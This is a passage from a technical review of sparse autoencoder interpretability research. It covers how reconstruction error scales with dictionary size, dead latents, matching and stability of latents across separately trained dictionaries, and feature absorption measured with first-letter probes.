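| 3,072 | 4 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 15% | 6.3% |
| 6,144 | 8 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 14% | 5.1% |
| 12,288 | 16 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 10% | 4.2% |
| 24,576 | 32 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 9% | 3.7% |
| 49,152 | 64 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 9% | 3.3% |
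| 98,304 | 128 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 6% | 3.0% |

The first doubling of the dictionary size lowered the error by 0.50 and the last by only 0.07. The error fell more slowly than it would under a plain power law, where each doubling lowers it by the same percentage. On average, each doubling lowered the error about 72% as much as the one before. If that continued, the error would level off at about 0.96, or 35% of its value with 768 latents.

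L0 rises by a quarter over the first three doublings, which may explain part of the early improvement. From 6,144 latents onwards, L0 is nearly constant, but the squared error still falls by 30%. The added latents also matter to the model's predictions, since the unrecovered loss falls by 76% over the whole series while the squared error falls by 58%.

### A scaling law for GPT-4

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, separated the effects of dictionary size and sparsity by using TopK SAEs. They trained SAEs on OpenAI's GPT-4, the largest with 16 million latents, and fitted a formula for the error at the end of training. The error here is a share of the error from always predicting the average activation. With m latents, of which k are active, the formula is

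$$L(m,k)=\exp(\alpha+\beta_k\ln k+\beta_m\ln m+\gamma\ln k\,\ln m)+\exp(\zeta+\eta\ln k)$$

The fitted constants are α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_m = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. The formula applies only when k is small compared with the dimension of the activations, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches that dimension.

For a fixed k, the first term is a power of m and the second is a floor that does not depend on m. The power is −(0.017 + 0.042 ln k), which is about −0.16 for k = 32 and −0.22 for k = 128. These are the values that the formula gives:

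| Active latents, k | First term, 1 million latents | First term, 16 million latents | Floor | Total, 16 million latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.157 | 0.100 | 0.199 | 0.299 |
| 128 | 0.100 | 0.054 | 0.177 | 0.231 |

Doubling the dictionary removes about 11% of the first term of the error at k = 32 and 14% at k = 128. Halving that term takes about 70 times as many latents at k = 32 and about 23 times as many at k = 128. Starting from 1 million latents and k = 32, quadrupling k lowers the total error by 22%, while making the dictionary 16 times as large lowers it by 16%. A small drift in L0 can therefore mask a large change in dictionary size or look like one.

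Gao and colleagues found that, with k held constant, autoencoders trained on larger models in the GPT-4 family need more latents to reach the same error, and that their error falls more slowly as latents are added. An expansion factor that works well for a small model may therefore not suit a large one.

### Training length

A sweep can also mix the effect of size with the effect of training. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE needs to converge grows roughly as m^0.6 for GPT-2 small and m^0.65 for GPT-4. By the GPT-2 small rule, an SAE with 98,304 latents needs about 18 times as many tokens as one with 768. Leask and colleagues trained all their SAEs on the same 300 million tokens, so the average latent was active on about 14 million training tokens in the smallest SAE and about 134,000 in the largest. If the largest ones had not converged, returns diminish faster in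 the table than they would with enough training.

The learning rate raises a similar problem. Gao and colleagues found that the largest rate at which training converges falls as 1/√m. By that rule, it would be 11 times lower for the largest of the GPT-2 SAEs than for the smallest, but Leask and colleagues used one rate for all eight. Both of Gao and colleagues' rules come from TopK SAEs, so they may not hold exactly for SAEs with a sparsity penalty.

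Templeton and colleagues looked for the numbers of latents and training steps that gave the lowest loss for a given amount of computation. As computation increased, the loss fell roughly as a power law, and the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. Larger dictionaries therefore had fewer training steps per latent, which helps keep the loss low but may leave the rarest latents badly trained.

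### Three ways to lower the error

Gao and colleagues warn that comparing the errors of SAEs of different sizes is unfair, because a larger dictionary allows each description to contain more information. When the dictionary size m is much larger than the number of active latents k, doubling m adds about k bits to the choice of which latents are active. For the larger GPT-2 SAEs, each doubling adds about 43 bits per token, even though L0 stays the same. In the extreme case of one latent per data point, the reconstruction is perfect but provides no information about the network's structure.

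The added latents can use this freedom to represent features that the dictionary lacked, to split or combine features that it already had, or to tile a manifold more finely. Tiling alone can produce a smooth curve of falling error. Suppose the data contain only a circle of radius 1, and an SAE may use one latent per point, at the best strength, from m evenly spaced directions. The average squared error is

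$$\frac12-\frac{\sin(2\pi/m)}{4\pi/m}$$

which is 0.18 for four latents, 0.050 for eight and 0.013 for 16. The dictionary has found no new feature at any step after the first.

The GPT-4 law gives some reason to think that missing features are not the whole explanation for GPT-4 either. If the first term came only from features without latents, its exponent would depend on how quickly feature frequencies fall with rank. Those frequencies are a property of GPT-4 and its text, so they should not change with k, but the fitted exponent does. Splitting and composition could make the exponent vary with k, since the number of active latents affects how much splitting and composition help. So could an encoder that finds the right latents more easily at some values of k.

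If a dictionary already contained everything that an SAE of that design could use, and training had converged, adding latents would not reduce the reconstruction error. The error was still falling at the largest sizes in every sweep, so on this evidence even the largest dictionaries are incomplete in some sense. They may be missing features, or only finer divisions of the features they have.

### The error that remains

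The floor in the GPT-4 law makes up about two thirds of the predicted error at k = 32 for the SAE with 16 million latents, and about three quarters at k = 128. Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor but included one because it substantially improved the fit. They suggest that the activations may contain other kinds of structure or, in the extreme case, unstructured noise. Adding latents would reduce the error from such noise so slowly that it would look like a floor.

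The height of the floor is uncertain, because it is an extrapolation. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in the conference version of *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, also show a fit against the computation C spent on training, as a fraction of what OpenAI spent on pretraining GPT-4:

$$L=0.09+0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

This law has a floor of 0.09, whereas the floor in the joint law is still 0.157 at k = 512. Unlimited computation should not reduce the error below what a fully trained SAE can reach, so at least one of the two floors must be wrong. The two laws match only in showing that the error falls very slowly over the range of sizes tested.

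Some of the remaining error may not come from missing latents. An L1 penalty causes shrinkage no matter how many latents the dictionary has. This could explain some of the levelling off in the GPT-2 series, but not the floor in GPT-4, where the SAEs used TopK instead of an L1 penalty. Encoders are another source of error, since Nelson and colleagues' five-step encoder lowered the error on Pythia-160M without extra latents.

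The remaining error looks more or less serious depending on the comparison. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the 16-million SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 98.2% of the predictive performance that it loses if the activations are set to zero. Zeroing the residual stream does so much damage, however, that even a poor reconstruction scores well on this measure. Gao and colleagues also found that GPT-4 with the reconstruction predicted text about as well as an ordinary language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation. The three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance in its activations unexplained.

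### How many of the added latents are active

Researchers test for dead latents on samples of different sizes. Bricken and colleagues used 100 million examples, while Templeton and colleagues and Gao and colleagues each used 10 million tokens. *ELROND* (2026), a study of image-generating diffusion models, counts the latents active on at least one of 50,000 gradients for the concept "monster".

| Study | Latents | Dead or unused | Active |
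|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | 4,096 | 4% | 3,928 |
| Templeton and colleagues | 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| Templeton and colleagues | 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Templeton and colleagues | 34 million | 65% | 11.7 million |
| Gao and colleagues | 16 million | 7% | 15.6 million |
| *ELROND* | 2,048 | 27% | 1,497 |
| *ELROND* | 8,192 | 62% | 3,151 |
| *ELROND* | 65,536 | 86% | 9,228 |

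The largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet has 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 11 times as many active ones. Plotting a property of these SAEs against their total number of latents would therefore understate how quickly it changes with the number of active latents.

The share of dead latents depends heavily on training, so a growing share doesn't necessarily mean that the dictionary has outgrown a canonical set of features. Gao and colleagues started each encoder as the transpose of its decoder and trained dead latents with an extra loss term. Only 7% of the latents in their dictionary of 16 million were dead, compared with up to 90% without such measures. Templeton and colleagues also expected that better training could reduce the share.

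*ELROND* draws a stronger conclusion from its own sweep, which kept k at 32. As the dictionary grew 32-fold, the number of active latents grew only about sixfold, so the paper describes the extra capacity as mostly unused and adopts an expansion factor of 1. But the number of active latents rose by 41% to 49% each time the dictionary doubled, with no sign of levelling off. The largest dictionary also had more latents than there were training gradients, so a shortage of data could explain much of the unused capacity. The number of active latents may behave differently in a language-model SAE trained on billions of tokens.

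Counting active latents can also make a dictionary look better than it is. Besides 168 dead latents, the dictionary of 4,096 that Bricken and colleagues studied had 292 that were active on fewer than one in a million examples. Almost none of these rare latents were interpretable, and the researchers thought they were probably an artefact of training. In a replication on another one-layer model, published alongside their paper, Neel Nanda found no dead latents, but more than half were active on fewer than one token in 10,000. Almost all of these had nearly the same encoder weights, and 95% of them were active together on one input, so counting these thousands of latents as separate features would be misleading.

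A test can also count a live latent as dead if it uses too few tokens. A feature that occurs on average once in 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 10 million, so its latent may not fire during a test of that length. This matters most for the largest dictionaries, which should have latents for the rarest features.

### Dictionary sizes in current use

Recent studies do not agree on an expansion factor. *Med-SegLens* (2026) compares factors of 8, 16 and 32 for a network that outlines structures in medical images. It describes the latents at 8 as broad and less interpretable, reports more splitting and a much higher share of dead latents at 32, and chooses 16 as the best compromise. That choice concerns usefulness for one task, and the dead latents at 32 may again be due as much to the training method as to the network.

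*From States to Dynamics* (2026) also uses a factor of 16, with 8,192 latents for a 512-dimensional network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. It compares eight SAE designs at only this size, so it cannot show whether their ranking would change with a larger or smaller dictionary.

At the other end, *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a factor of only 0.5. Its SAE has 3,840 latents for an input of 7,680 dimensions, which joins the 1,280-dimensional activations from six steps of image generation. Relative to a single step, the factor is 3. If the same features persist from step to step, joining the steps multiplies the dimensions without adding many features, so the same dictionary can count as small or overcomplete depending on how the researcher arranges the input.

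## Matching latents between separately trained dictionaries

Reconstruction error falls as a dictionary grows, whether the new latents represent missing features or pieces of old ones, so researchers can learn more by comparing individual latents from separately trained SAEs. If a latent in a small SAE has a close match in every larger one, it may correspond to a real feature of the network. If latents change with the dictionary size, the random starting weights or the training text, at least some of them depend on choices unrelated to the network.

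### When two latents count as the same

The latents of an SAE have no meaningful order, so researchers have to match them between dictionaries by similarity. The usual measure is the cosine similarity between decoder directions, which can be computed from the weights alone. The main alternative is the correlation between activations over many inputs, which is high when two latents are active on the same inputs at proportional strengths.

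Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that decoder similarity and activation similarity can disagree completely, even for SAEs that reconstruct perfectly. Suppose two SAEs each have one latent that is active on English text and another that is active on French text, and all four latents have the same decoder direction. The English latent of the first SAE and the French latent of the second have a cosine similarity of 1 but are never active together. Conversely, two features that always occur together at equal strength can have perpendicular directions, so their latents would have identical activations but a cosine similarity of 0. In practice, the two measures mostly agree. Leask and colleagues found that for pairs of latents in two GPT-2 SAEs with a cosine similarity above 0.5, decoder similarity accounted for 87% of the variation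 in activation similarity.

Most studies count two latents as a match if their cosine is at least 0.7, which means an angle of at most about 46°. Unrelated directions almost never come this close. Among 98,304 random directions in 768 dimensions, the nearest to a given direction typically has a cosine of about 0.16 with it. But latents for different, related concepts can also pass the threshold. In the picture book, the direction for "blue square" has a cosine of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with both "blue" and "square", so it counts as a match for either.

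Activation similarity has the same weakness. If a latent splits into several latents with the same direction, each active on its own set of inputs, Suvorikova and colleagues show that the similarity between the old latent and the i-th piece is

$$\rho_i=\sqrt{\frac{m_i}{m}}$$

where m is the old latent's total squared activation and mᵢ is the part that falls on the inputs of piece i. (They don't subtract the averages, as an ordinary correlation does, but for rarely active latents this makes little difference.) A piece with half of the total has a similarity of 0.71 and passes a threshold of 0.7, while a piece with a third has 0.58 and fails. By the same formula, a parent latent that has lost almost half of its squared activation to absorption still matches its former self. A match at 0.7 can therefore conceal some of the splitting, composition and absorption that researchers hope to detect.

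Nearest-neighbour matching can pair several latents with the same latent in the other SAE. One-to-one matching prevents this. The Hungarian algorithm, for example, finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. A stricter rule, exclusive matching, counts a pair only if neither latent has a second candidate above the threshold. This would exclude a "blue square" latent that matches both "blue" and "square". Nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching give almost the same results for SAEs of the same size. When the sizes differ, one-to-one matching always leaves some latents of the larger SAE unmatched.

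### Adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one

Leask and colleagues introduced stitching to find out what the latents of a larger SAE contribute. They take a latent from the larger SAE and add its output to the smaller SAE's reconstruction. If the latent represents something the smaller SAE lacks, the reconstruction error falls, and they call it a novel latent. If the smaller SAE already represents it, the reconstruction contains the same information twice and the error rises, and they call it a reconstruction latent.

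Testing every combination of latents would take too much computation, so decoder cosine similarity served as a shortcut. For the GPT-2 SAEs, adding a latent to the smaller SAE tended to lower the error if its highest cosine similarity with any latent already there was below 0.7, and to raise it otherwise. By this rule, 657 of the latents in the 1,536-latent SAE were novel compared with the 768-latent SAE. Adding all 657 to the smaller SAE lowered its error by almost 10%, a little over half of the difference in error between the two SAEs.

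One of the novel latents responds to the phrase "make sure". The nearest latents in the smaller SAE have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. On tokens where this latent is active, the smaller SAE's squared error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rises from 2.23 to 2.52. The pattern is similar when averaged over all 657 novel latents. When both SAEs were the same size, 94% of latents had a match, so differences between training runs do not explain the novelty.

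The other 879 latents outnumber the 768 in the smaller SAE, so at least 111 of them must share a partner. Leask and colleagues linked all pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.7 and swapped each connected group as a whole, replacing the old latents with the new ones. Nearly all swaps lowered the number of active latents. Most raised the error slightly, but on average the error fell. Some groups showed ordinary splitting, with one old latent and two narrower new ones. In others, a new latent was close to several old ones, which suggests composition.

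Leask and colleagues repeated the analysis on two Gemma Scope SAEs, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. It worked the same way, but the cosine that best separated novel latents from reconstruction latents was 0.4. A latent with a cosine of 0.5 would therefore count as redundant in Gemma but novel in the earlier model, so match rates at a single threshold are not strictly comparable between models.

Stitching is good evidence that the smaller SAEs are incomplete, since adding the novel latents reduces their error. It is weaker evidence that each novel latent represents a new feature. A latent that combines four perpendicular features equally has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with each, so it would count as novel under the 0.7 rule even if the smaller SAE had latents for all four.

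### Decoder directions as sums of other directions

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. It approximated each direction using, on average, four of its 2,304 meta-latents, and explained 55% of the variance in the directions. If the directions were random in 768 dimensions, the best four of 2,304 meta-latents would explain less than a tenth of the variance, so the decoder directions share a lot of structure.

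Many of the decompositions make sense to a person. The meta-SAE broke a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. It broke a latent for rugby into sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland and words that start with R. Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the meta-latents active for a given latent and asked it to pick the description of that latent from five options. GPT-4o-mini was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The four wrong options described random latents, so recognising the general topic would often have been enough to pick the right one.

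The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-latents' directions with the nearest directions from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction was only slightly worse. They conclude that latents in larger SAEs are often compositions of latents in smaller ones, and therefore not atomic.

But a direction can be written as a sum without representing a composite feature. The 45% of the variance that the meta-SAE leaves unexplained may contain whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. A network may also give related features overlapping directions and still read each one separately, as Garg and colleagues showed. The directions for all physicists might then share a component even though the network represents each physicist as a unit. The capital E in the Einstein decomposition could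 also be a trace of absorption, like the "starts with S" component in the latent for "short".

Peng and colleagues give an example in which they decompose a direction from a smaller SAE into directions from a larger one, whereas Leask and colleagues took the parts from smaller SAEs. One latent in Peng and colleagues' SAE with 4,096 latents responds to mathematical transforms and also to questions about the robots in the *Transformers* films. They write its direction as a sum of directions from an SAE with 131,072 latents, including those for the word "transform", the film franchise, electrical transformers and the idea of change.

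Both decompositions can be accurate, so knowing that one direction is a sum of others does not show which directions the network uses as units. Researchers would have to intervene on the network to find out, for example by testing whether its response to the Einstein direction differs from what its responses to the parts predict.

### Latents that persist at every larger size

Peng and colleagues measured the persistence of features directly, prompted by the theorem that common features reappear in every larger dictionary. They used two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector for search and comparison. Google's gemini-embedding-2 produces vectors with 3,072 dimensions, and llama-embed-nemotron-8b produces vectors with 4,096. For each model, they trained TopK SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on about 90 million texts.

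They called a latent persistent if it had a one-to-one match at a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 in every larger SAE. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of Gemini latents and 69.4% of Nemotron latents were persistent. When they matched latents by activation correlation instead, the figures were 59.7% for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron. The table gives the decoder cosine results for the three sizes they examined most closely. The last column shows how many Gemini latents had a match in a second SAE of the same size with a different random start.

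| Latents | Expansion factor, Gemini / Nemotron | Larger SAEs to match | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Matched at same size, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.17 / 0.13 | 8 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 1.3 / 1.0 | 5 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 10.7 / 8.0 | 2 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

The figure of about 70% comes from dictionaries that are hardly overcomplete. At 4,096 latents, the Nemotron SAE has exactly one latent per dimension. At 32,768 latents, which is closer to the expansion factors other researchers use, fewer than half persist, even though each needs a match in only two larger SAEs instead of five. The number of persistent Gemini latents still grows with dictionary size, from 303 to 2,974 to 15,881, as the recovery principle predicts.

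The last column shows that retraining an SAE with 32,768 latents from a different random start loses almost as many latents as moving to larger SAEs does. Retraining alone may therefore account for most of the loss behind the low figure at that size. At 512 latents, nearly all latents survive a new random start but about 40% fail to persist at larger sizes, so growth accounts for most of the change.

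Peng and colleagues also raised k, the number of active latents, with dictionary size, from 32 in SAEs of up to 4,096 latents to 128 in the two largest. To check the effect, they replaced some of the smaller SAEs with versions trained at k = 128, but kept the original larger SAEs. At 4,096 latents, persistence fell to 58.7% for Gemini and 63.6% for Nemotron, but three of the five larger SAEs still had k = 64, so sparsity was not constant. At 32,768 latents, where both larger SAEs also had k = 128, holding k constant lowered persistence from 48.5% in the main run to 39.3% for Gemini and raised it slightly, from 38.9% to 41.5%, for Nemotron.

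Common latents were more likely to persist. Within an SAE with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent is more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one about 80% to 92% of the time. This fits the recovery principle, but rare latents also get fewer training examples, which alone could make them less reproducible.

### How both results could be right

The two papers' headline figures measure different things, so they do not contradict each other. Leask and colleagues counted latents in a larger SAE that have no match in a smaller one, while Peng and colleagues counted latents in a smaller SAE that have matches in larger ones. If all 768 latents of the small GPT-2 SAE persisted and matching were one-to-one, half of the 1,536 latents in the next SAE would still be new. A novelty rate of 43% is therefore compatible with every latent in the smaller SAE persisting.

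The studies disagree mainly about whether the latents of large SAEs are mostly combinations. The sparsity rule may explain part of the disagreement, since the L1 penalty of the GPT-2 SAEs rewards composition and a large enough TopK budget does not. Dictionary size may explain more, since the meta-SAE decomposed a dictionary with an expansion factor of 64, whereas the largest factors Peng and colleagues tested were 43 and 32.

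The activations also differ. Each GPT-2 vector describes one token in its context, while each vector from an embedding model describes a whole text. Whole texts may have a more stable set of features, such as their topics, than tokens do.

Both results could hold for the same dictionary. Suppose a small SAE has a latent for "blue" and a larger one has only "blue square", "blue circle" and "blue triangle". The "blue" latent persists by decoder cosine, because each of the three has a cosine of 0.71 with it. It doesn't persist by activation similarity, because each is active on only a third of the blue pictures, which gives a similarity of 0.58. Cases like this could explain part of the drop from 72.6% to 59.7% for Gemini. But the two totals are close enough that most latents that persist by direction must also pass the activation test, unless many latents pass only the activation test.

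Neither paper compares an L1 penalty with TopK on the same activations. Doing so across several dictionary sizes, with both similarity measures, would separate the effect of the sparsity rule from that of the data.

### Different random starts

The same-size comparison in the table suggests that some of the difference between dictionaries of different sizes would appear even if their sizes were equal. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this by training SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched latents with the Hungarian algorithm, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

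Two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on the small language model Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. Two with 131,072 latents, trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. The two pairs were trained on different models, but within Pythia-160M the overlap also fell as the number of latents rose. It fell when more latents could be active at once, and rose with longer training.

Training more SAEs produced matches for some of the remaining latents, but in a set of nine, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in another SAE, with a similarity of only 0.10, activated on characters inside longer words.

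In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how often each latent reappears across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2 small. For each latent, they recorded the share of other runs that contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. This share averaged about 0.75. Many latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and relatively few fell in between. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. They then repeated the measurement for several models, layers and sizes.

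| Model and layer | 16,384 latents, stable / unstable | 32,768 latents, stable / unstable | 65,536 latents, stable / unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 4 | 34% / 22% | 36% / 16% | 39% / 9% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 7 | 45% / 8% | 44% / 7% | 43% / 5% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 42% / 14% | 56% / 11% | 63% / 5% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 51% / 6% | 57% / 10% | 32% / 47% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 56% / 1% | 55% / 1% | 48% / 2% |

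In these results, larger SAEs agree less in some settings but not in others. In layer 4 of Pythia-160M, larger dictionaries were more stable, while in layer 7 almost half of the latents in the largest dictionary were unstable. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement declined with size in the same model, but they used the output of a feedforward layer instead of the residual stream and required the encoder weights to match.

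The sparsity rule had a clearer effect. In another comparison on GPT-2 with 16,384 latents, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81% of latents were stable and 0.3% unstable in an SAE with an L1 penalty and an L0 of 62. In a TopK SAE with k = 64, 52% were stable and 10% unstable, though it explained more of the variance (89% compared with 83%). Paulo and Belrose also found L1 SAEs more stable than TopK ones. This probably helps explain why Leask and colleagues found that 94% of latents matched between GPT-2 SAEs of equal size.

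### What happens to the latents that do not reappear

In GPT-2, the unstable latents mostly respond to superficial patterns, such as words that begin with "Tor". They are active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues found that deleting unstable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than deleting stable ones, even when they deleted four times as many to compensate for their less frequent activation.

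These latents may still describe something real. If many features lie in the same plane, an SAE with only a few latents for that plane can place them at many different angles with about the same error, so separate runs may recover the same plane but different directions within it. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this on artificial data in 32 dimensions, with 80 ordinary features and 20 features confined to one plane. The ordinary features reappeared in nearly every run, but those in the plane did so only about a quarter of the time. Feature manifolds could cause the same kind of instability, since a circle also spans a plane and has no special direction within it.

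GPT-2's unstable latents also occupy a region that separate runs share. The main directions of variation among one SAE's unstable latents account for another SAE's unstable latents nearly as well as for its own. However, this region is large, with an effective number of dimensions that is 59% to 65% of the full 768, or roughly 450 to 500, compared with about 80% for an equal number of stable latents. The artificial example shows that confinement to a small subspace can cause instability, but GPT-2's unstable latents are only somewhat more confined than its stable ones.

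Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for ways to predict from a single SAE which latents are stable, meaning that they reappear in separately trained SAEs. One predictor is crowding, the average cosine between a latent's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. Crowded latents reappeared more often than isolated ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a crowded region leaves more freedom to rotate. In a TopK SAE for Pythia-70M, crowding alone ranked a stable latent above an unstable one 82% of the time, compared with 61% for activation frequency.

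A latent in a crowded region could match merely because some direction is always nearby. Lim and colleagues therefore compared activations and found a median correlation of 0.90 between matched latents but at most 0.03 between a latent and its second-best match, so the matched latents do respond to the same inputs. They suggest that the pattern may arise because crowded regions contain important concepts that take up latents in every run.

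Latents that share a parent's direction lie close together, so splitting and absorption should produce crowded groups. If the crowded latents in these SAEs formed this way, the latents produced by splitting would be among the most reproducible.

Lim and colleagues kept the expansion factor at 16, so their results do not isolate the effect of dictionary size. At k = 64, between 56% and 67% of latents were stable in four models with dictionaries of 8,192 to 16,384 latents. Changing k had a much larger effect. For Pythia-70M, which has 512 dimensions, 64% of latents were stable at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and only 3% at k = 256. Most latents were dead at k = 256, but even among the live ones only about 16% were stable. At that setting, an SAE has half as many active latents as dimensions and can reconstruct the same vector in many ways.

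### Different training text

Training on different text is a harder test than changing the random initialization, because it also changes how common each feature is. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections: the full set, datasets built from Wikipedia, datasets without Wikipedia, and two random groups of datasets. When the text differed, between 26% and 59% of latents had a match by decoder direction, and between 22% and 61% had a match by activation.

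For comparison, they applied principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the data vary along them, to the same five collections. At most 15% of the components matched, and only about 1% did for a typical pair of collections. This suggests that the overlap between SAEs is not just a result of similar data. But principal components are a weak baseline, because when the data vary almost equally along two components, a small change in the data can rotate both. An SAE with 16,384 latents also has more chances of a match, since it has four or five times as many directions as there are components.

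Some of the pairs also share text, since the full set contains the other collections. Peng and colleagues did not report a second random start at 16,384 latents, but between random starts, 87% of latents matched at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768. The figures for different text are at or below this range, so changing the text probably reduces agreement somewhat more than a new random start alone. The recovery principle predicts this, because a feature that is common in one collection and rare in another may get a latent in only one SAE.

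### Agreement and shared bias

A latent that reappears in many runs is unlikely to be an accident of one random start, but it could still be a product of the method. Principal component analysis gives the same directions each time on the same data, which is no evidence that the network uses them. Likewise, if an L1 penalty favours one combined "blue square" latent over separate "blue" and "square" latents, it does so in every run, so the combined latent will reappear across runs.

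In the SAEs with 512 latents, 91.8% of latents matched across random starts, a higher share than in any larger SAE in the table. Yet according to Peng and colleagues, SAEs this small tend to merge related atoms into one latent. Separate runs can learn the same merged latents because the best mixture, as in feature hedging, depends on how often the features occur together, which is the same in every run on the same text.

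Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, and almost all of the stability disappeared, although automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well. SAE training therefore does not produce stable latents from any activations whatsoever, and the stable latents of the trained GPT-2 must reflect some structure that GPT-2 learned. The experiment does not rule out that these latents are combinations of features, since a network with random weights may have no learned features to combine.

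Low agreement between runs is also hard to interpret, because it may mean that the network has no unique set of features, or only that training fails to find one that exists. In experiments by Korznikov and colleagues on artificial data built from a known set of features, most SAE designs missed nearly all of those features.

Agreement between dictionaries is more informative when more of the conditions differ. Peng and colleagues compared an SAE for Gemini with one for Nemotron, each with 131,072 latents. They matched latents by activation because the two models' directions lie in different spaces. About 11,000 latents, or 8% of each dictionary, matched at a correlation of 0.7, including latents for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and half-angle identities in trigonometry. A random start or the geometry of a single model cannot explain these matches. However, both SAEs used TopK and almost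 the same texts, so the matches may reflect regularities in the text that any such SAE would pick out.

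## Testing dictionaries of different sizes against labelled concepts

Two dictionaries can both contain a similar latent that merges several features, so a match between them does not show what the latent represents. Researchers can check what latents represent more directly for properties they can label. They take inputs that share a property, such as words that begin with S, look for the latent that best predicts it, and repeat the search in SAEs of other sizes.

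Precision is the share of a latent's active inputs that have the property. Recall is the share of inputs with the property on which the latent is active. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Splitting and absorption lower a general latent's recall, because it stops activating on some of its inputs, but its precision stays high. If precision is 0.95, a fall in recall from 0.95 to 0.37 lowers F1 from 0.95 to 0.53. These tests cover only properties that someone has thought to label. They usually score only the best latent for each property, so a dictionary can do well even if most of its latents match none of the labelled properties.

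### First letters in Gemma 2

To find out whether SAEs have a latent for each first letter, Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts with examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a classifier based on a single direction, on the residual stream activations at the new word. They then chose the latent whose encoder weights were closest to the direction of that letter's probe. Choosing the latent that best predicted the letter gave nearly the same results.

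The test covered the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, which have expansion factors of about 7 and 28. No SAE matched the probes. The chosen latents had high precision and low recall at a low L0, and the reverse at a high L0. Average F1 was best at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best L0 also varied by letter, and for rare letters such as Z it was the lowest available.

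Chanin and colleagues also tried to change the model's answer by switching off the latent for a word's true first letter and setting the latent for another letter to its usual strength. This worked better with the SAEs of 16,000 latents than with those of 65,000. Absorption could explain the difference. If latents for individual words carry part of the first-letter information, switching off the letter's latent leaves that part in place.

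### Measuring absorption

A latent can have low recall simply because it is a poor classifier, so Chanin and colleagues devised a stricter test for absorption. They first identify the main latents for a letter by starting with the best one and adding others as long as each raises the combined classifier's F1 by more than 0.03. In one SAE, a second latent for L raised F1 by about 0.08 because the SAE had separate latents for capital and lowercase L.

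Next, they collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which no main latent is active. For each word, they estimate how much deleting each active latent would lower the model's score for the correct letter relative to the average score of the other letters. They count the word as absorbed if one latent's effect exceeds every other latent's by at least 1.0 and that latent's direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. For "short", latent 1085 had an effect above 6, while every other latent's effect was well below 0.5.

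The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly. Suppose the probe correctly classifies 1,000 words that begin with S, the main latents miss 150 of them, and 60 of those pass the deletion test. The absorption rate is then 6%.

Chanin and colleagues found higher absorption rates in wider SAEs and in SAEs with lower L0. Both trends fit the explanation that absorption lets an SAE use fewer active latents. A wider dictionary has room for more latents that represent individual words, and a tighter sparsity constraint increases the benefit of activating fewer latents. They also found absorption in SAEs with an L1 penalty for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and in TopK SAEs for the Llama model. They concluded that changing the size or sparsity of an SAE is probably not enough to solve the problem.

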